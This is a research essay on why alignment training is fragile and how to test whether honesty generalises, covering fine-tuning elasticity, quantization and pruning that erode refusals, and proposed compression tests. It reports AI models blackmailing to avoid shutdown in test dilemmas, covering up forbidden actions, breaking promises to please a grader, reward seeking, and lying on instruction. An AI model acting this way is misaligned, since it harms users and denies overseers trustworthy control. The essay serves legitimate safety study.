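After pretraining, developers train models to behave well, but a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo much of this training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain this fragility by treating training as the compression of several datasets by one model of limited size. Improving the fit to one dataset may then worsen the fit to another, and a large dataset has more influence than a small one.

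Their theorem covers three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller set of alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller set added later. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two are comparable, and let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|,

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, adding D₃ changes the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and they call the effect elasticity.

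The proof's main assumption is that response probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more likely than the rest, with the same parameters for all three datasets. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes an ideal compressor trained on all the data together, while developers train models in stages. It is more convincing about the size of the change than about its direction, because the adjusted measure is a constant minus the compressed length. An increase should therefore mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse. The case that alignment weakens first therefore depends on their experiments.

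One experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its starting point than forwards. The researchers fine-tuned models in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

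A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse after the bad ones. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. It was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining.

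When the film-review models learned from negative examples first and positive ones second, they again quickly lost what they had learned first. Elasticity therefore favours whatever behaviour the model learned from the most data, and the theorem applies whether that behaviour is good or bad.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far good behaviour generalises in Anthropic's models. Their main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach a goal by unethical means. In one, a model due for shutdown discovers from emails that an engineer is having an affair, and can use this for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

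They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. For a second dataset, they used the same kind of dilemmas but generated the responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics, so the responses gave reasons for the good behaviour. They removed this instruction before training. In a third dataset, a user rather than the AI faced a difficult ethical choice, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

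| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with reasons, in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

Training on good actions alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI in it only talked to a user and never had to act. This result depended on the quality of the advice, since the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how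 Claude should behave).

A low score on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

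The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The training included no example conversations showing the desired behaviour, and none of the texts were written to resemble the test. A large collection of these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to resort to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it.

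Kutasov and colleagues don't know exactly why these methods work. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards.

### Why good behaviour may spread less reliably

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says that Anthropic increasingly needs research into its models' internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Kutasov and colleagues had to search for training methods whose benefits carried over to unfamiliar situations, though they did find some. In Soligo and colleagues' work, by contrast, bad advice spread without any help, and confining it took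 a special penalty. The tendency to learn the more economical general rule, which spreads bad behaviour, therefore can't be relied on to spread good behaviour too.

Some of this contrast comes from the standards people apply, so a good rule and a bad rule that spread equally far would still look very different. Researchers regard bad behaviour as widespread if it appears in 40 per cent of unrelated answers, but good behaviour only if it appears in nearly all of them. After training on good actions alone, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well 85 per cent of the time, and its developers reasonably counted that as a failure.

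The imperfect-condition account suggests a further reason. Bad medical advice is very unlikely under the original model, so a narrow rule adds many bits to the loss each time it fails to recognize a medical question. Dropping the condition avoids this loss. Good behaviour is often likely already. If the original model gives a good answer a probability of 0.8, a narrow rule that fails to apply adds only about 0.3 bits, so replacing it with a general rule would reduce the loss very little. This remains a conjecture until someone compares narrow and general versions of a good behaviour, as Soligo and colleagues did for a bad one.

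Which rule is easier to learn also depends on what the model has learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples fitted more than one general rule, and the earlier documents affected which one the models learned, so models trained on different specifications could end up with different values.

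Claude's good behaviour also seems to depend partly on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. If so, its safety training taught it something closer to "Claude behaves well" than to "behave well".

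The format of the training examples can restrict good behaviour as well as bad. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they could act on their own. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations made the models improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful for the task. A rule that applied only to plain conversations would have fitted the old examples but not the new ones.

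## What could a compression test of a safety behaviour detect, and what would it miss?

A model that declines to deceive its users may have learned a general rule of honesty or a long list of situations in which honesty earned a reward. A model that learned the rule would behave differently from one that learned the list in situations unlike any in training, such as when a shop's assistant could close a sale by hiding a defect, or a coding agent could leave a failed test out of its progress report.

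Researchers could adapt the methods described so far into three tests of which kind of mechanism a model has. These tests are proposals, although researchers have already tried parts of each.

### Code length in new situations

This test measures how many bits it takes to encode honest conduct using the model's own probabilities.

1. Write several families of situations in which deceiving the user would be tempting. Include some in which a false statement deceives nobody, such as a line in a play, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the more cautious action.
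2. For each situation, offer the model two actions in random order and record the probability p that it takes the right one. The cost is −log₂ p bits.
3. Measure the average cost in each family before any further training.
4. Train the model on ten examples from one family, recording the cost of each example before training on it. Then measure the cost in all the families again.
5. Repeat with the examples in different orders, and with shuffled labels as a control.

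The model has to choose what to do, not say which action is honest, because a model that can identify the honest action could still lie. The repeats matter because a code length from a single run is only an estimate and depends on the order of the examples, as Donoway and colleagues point out.

The table shows four possible results, with invented code lengths in bits per situation. At 1 bit, the model predicts the right action no better than a coin toss, and at 0.03 bits it gives that action a probability of 98 per cent.

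| Before training | Same family, after ten examples | Other families, after ten examples | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | The model already acts honestly in all the families |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A few examples select a behaviour that covers all the families |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | The model learns each family separately |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | The model needs many more examples to learn even one family |

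The second row would be good evidence of a general mechanism. Ten two-way choices contain about 10 bits, too few to describe the right behaviour in several unrelated families, so the model must already have contained something that covers them.

The first row is harder to interpret because the model may have trained on similar situations, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had before the blackmail test. The families therefore need to differ from the training data in both format and subject.

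### A narrow and a general version

Soligo and colleagues' comparison of narrow and general solutions for bad medical advice could also work for honesty.

1. Choose a model that often deceives users when tempted. Train one copy to be honest in customer service only, with a penalty that keeps its predictions in other settings close to the original's.
2. Train a second copy on the same examples plus honest examples from other settings, until it is honest in all of them.
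3. Rescale each update to a range of parameter norms and compare the two copies' losses on the customer-service examples.
4. Add the same proportion of noise to both updates and compare the losses again.
5. Remove the penalty and the extra examples, continue training both copies on customer service alone, and see whether either becomes more like the other.

If the general copy reaches a lower loss with a smaller norm, tolerates more noise and stays general in the last step, honest examples from customer service would tend to make this model honest everywhere. If the narrow copy does better, developers can't rely on honesty spreading from one setting and need examples from many settings. The starting model has to be deceptive because one that already favours honest answers would have too little loss left to compare.

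Either result would show which solution training favours, but a model already in use may have reached a different one.

Further training can also reveal differences between two versions that behave alike. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained on assigned rules with models trained on rules grounded in values. After ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, they lied at similar rates on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The rates were 25.2 per cent for assigned rules and 22.7 per cent for value-grounded ones. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, they were 29.4 and 20.0 per cent. Assigned and value-grounded rules aren't the same as narrow and general ones, but researchers could use similar training in the last step of this test.

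### Damage to the weights

If honesty depends on many separately stored cases, damage that destroys memorized text might destroy it too.

1. Damage copies of the model by pruning, quantization and random noise. Use several strengths, with several random draws at each.
2. Measure each copy's recitation of memorized text, logical reasoning and honest conduct.
3. Check that each copy still knows the facts it would need to be honest about. A shop assistant that has forgotten a defect isn't deceiving anyone by failing to mention it.
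4. Compare the strengths at which the abilities fail.

If honesty fails when recitation does, it probably relies on weights that few other inputs use. Those weights could hold a lookup table or a specialized rule. Merullo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with arithmetic. Honesty probably relies on widely shared components if it survives as long as logical reasoning. That would be evidence against the model storing a separate entry for each situation, but the shared component could be a general habit of caution.

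Distillation is a weaker version of this test. Researchers could train a new student model on its teacher's honest answers in one family of situations and test it in others. Whether or not the student answered honestly there, the result would be weak evidence about the teacher, because a student can learn a rule from a teacher that stores a lookup table, or miss an ability that its teacher's answers don't show.

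### Safety behaviours after quantization and pruning

Safety behaviours can fail even when a model's general performance seems intact. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, produced seven of the nine. But a format that uses slightly more than 5 bits per weight changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model, according to an AI judge.

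It would be tempting to conclude that refusal relies on fragile, table-like entries. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows why that doesn't follow. Rounding changes a grid of weights W by some error E. Kaya built altered models with weights

W′ = W + aE,

where a = 1 reproduces the real rounding and a = −1 reverses every error. Six further versions had random errors of the same size, made either by shuffling E or by drawing new noise.

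Two of the three models tested changed their behaviour at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the researcher had started, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: continues harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B: complies with jailbreaks |
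|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The effects of the reversed errors were not statistically significant on their own, but they differed clearly from those of the real rounding, so the direction of the change depended on the particular rounding errors, not only on their size. Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Half of the real rounding error reduced its compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed its predictions of ordinary text.

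A single quantized copy therefore can't show whether a behaviour depends on a table or a rule. Even the random errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's result by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a damage test has to average over many random draws. *Aligned but Fragile* argues more broadly that generic perturbations may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. Kaya's random errors had little effect on average, but larger errors might have more.

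Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased while overall bias scores hardly changed. Comparing such figures with those from a lightly damaged copy helps to interpret them. In Kaya's experiment, 8-bit rounding changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

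Pruning also gives mixed results. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that removing 10 or 20 per cent of a model's weights destabilized its safety training, more in some models than in others. But *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) used a search to choose about 3 per cent of the parameters, and removing them reduced unsafe answers. Removing 3 per cent uniformly in a single pass also made the model slightly safer, but cut its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. The effect of pruning on safety therefore depends heavily on which weights are removed.

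In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to honesty than refusing harmful requests. They asked quantized models to judge whether statements were true. At 16 bits, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 93 per cent of negated statements, such as "The capital of the United States is not New York." At 4 bits it scored 92 to 93 per cent. At 2 bits it scored 92 per cent with one quantization method and 49 per cent, about the level of guessing, with another.

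Fu and colleagues also told quantized models that they were dishonest assistants that always lie. This often made them give false answers, even though their internal signals still distinguished true statements from false ones. A compressed model can therefore retain knowledge of the truth and still lie when told to. None of these experiments tested whether a model would deceive a user to achieve a goal of its own, so they don't show how damage would affect that behaviour.

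### One input in a million

A model could be honest almost everywhere and still have a rare, serious exception. Suppose that on one input in a million it gives the honest action a probability of only one in a million. Encoding the honest action there costs about 20 bits. In 100,000 randomly chosen examples, the expected extra cost is

100,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 20 = 2 bits.

Encoding ordinary honest conduct at 0.03 bits per example would take about 3,000 bits over the same sample, so an extra 2 bits would be impossible to notice. The 2-bit average is also misleading, because about 90 per cent of samples this size would contain no such input and need no extra bits.

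Donoway and colleagues use a simple model to describe the general problem, in which the data are a mixture of separate kinds of input. If a rule saves Δ bits on a kind that makes up a share π of the inputs, learning it saves an average of πΔ bits per example. Here that is 0.00002 bits, so excess description length (EDL) barely registers such a rule.

The other two tests have the same weakness if they average over ordinary inputs. Measuring the size of the whole model wouldn't help either, because a condition that picks out one input in a million can take as few as 20 bits to specify, for example as a match on 20 yes-or-no features. That is negligible in a model whose description runs to billions of bits.

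Researchers can also choose inputs deliberately instead of at random. If they suspect that a model becomes deceptive when it handles large payments or believes that nobody is monitoring it, they can write a separate set of such situations and report its code length separately. If their guess is right, a single example takes 20 bits to encode, which reveals the problem. Automated searches for bad behaviour can find conditions that nobody had thought of, but failing to find bad behaviour doesn't prove that the model has none.

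### A short rule that isn't honesty

A model could also pass all three tests by following a short, general rule with the wrong aim, such as "please the grader" (the automated process that scores a model's answers in training). If the grader always rewards honesty, this rule leads to the same actions as "be honest".

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect rules of this kind. Difficult tasks require complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple mechanisms. A simple mechanism can produce complicated behaviour if the network learns to search, considering possible actions and choosing the one that best serves some goal. A search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the right action for every input. But its goal only has to produce good results in training, so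 that goal may differ from the one the developers intended. Pressure to compress can therefore favour a general mechanism without ensuring that it has the right goal.

More varied training may make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

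If training is divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn rewards in a tenth of the training, while working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the environments can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even when it starts out very rare.

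A trait can spread without being rewarded directly. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Another trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait couldn't spread if no available action showed it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish pleasing the grader from doing what developers want. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task and that company leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

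Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
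| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

These results show how misleading a code-length test could be. Suppose the probability were the same in every situation. When the models believed the grader rewarded honesty, keeping the promise would take 0.14 bits to encode for the later version and 0.40 bits for the earlier one, so the later version would seem more honest. With the opposite belief, the code length would rise to 2.9 bits for the later version but only to 0.74 bits for the earlier one.

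Researchers could therefore run each compression test under contrasting beliefs about the grader. A model that follows an honesty rule should compress about equally well under both. Adding more honest examples to training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also earns full reward on those examples.

This remedy requires researchers to think of the rival rule in advance. A model might instead be trying to please the user or avoid getting caught. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but without a grader it would no longer have this reason not to cheat.

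It is uncertain how common reward-seeking is. Højmark and colleagues found that it increased during o3's training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Whether "please the grader" is the shorter rule also depends on what the model already represents. The rule takes few bits to add to a model that can predict its graders well, but many more to build from scratch.

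### Facts and exceptions that don't compress

A long description isn't always a sign of brittle behaviour, because some good conduct depends on details that no general rule can supply. Suppose 50 countries each choose, more or less arbitrarily, one of eight possible laws about what a seller must tell a buyer. Each choice takes 3 bits to specify, so the list takes 150 bits. A model that replaced the list with one simple principle would have a shorter description but would give some buyers too little information.

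Honesty also has exceptions that depend on context. A model can speak a villain's lines in a play or bluff in poker without deceiving the user. It may also have to withhold private information without saying anything false about it. Pressure to compress could remove these distinctions along with the memorization that developers want to avoid.

One solution is to separate the facts from the rule by putting the relevant law in the prompt and measuring the description length of honest conduct given that law. The remaining description should be short if the model applies a general rule, even if the list of laws is long. This test would provide little evidence about whether the model remembers the law without being given it, but a separate test of factual recall could measure that. Exceptions are harder to separate, because people may disagree about whether a particular omission is deceptive.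 If the labels reflect arbitrary judgements by the people who wrote them, those judgements add to the description length.

### Behavioural tests, circuits and proofs

Ordinary behavioural tests remain the most direct way to find out whether a model deceives users. Testers can focus on the situations where deception would do the most harm, and one clear lie disproves the claim that the model never lies. A compression test could add evidence about how far good results are likely to extend beyond the situations tested, but a model's short description matters less than evidence that it lies to customers.

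Circuit analysis could help identify which short rule a model follows. The model's behaviour might depend on an internal signal for whether the user would be misled, or on one for what the grader will approve. Researchers could change each signal separately and see which change alters the behaviour.

However, finding a relevant signal may not be enough to detect a change in behaviour. Earlier research identified a single direction in models' internal signals that controls refusal. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ version examined, including those that refused far less often. Kaya found that quantization moved the models' signals along this direction by similar amounts whether or not their behaviour changed.

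A mathematical proof can check whether an explanation of a network is good enough to guarantee its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list, then used computers to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks across all possible lists.

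The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Researchers can cover many lists at once by checking this for smaller groups of numbers.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave stronger guarantees. Proof length can therefore measure how far an explanation compresses the network's behaviour, and the strength of the guarantee shows how much the explanation misses. The main difficulty was the small, irregular parts of the weights that the explanation left out. A proof has to allow for the worst case in each of them, and these allowances quickly add up.

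Such a proof covers every input in its range, unlike a random sample. But a guarantee of 99 per cent accuracy can't rule out an exception that affects one input in a million. A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. The largest number in a list is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of deception that a computer could check in every possible conversation.
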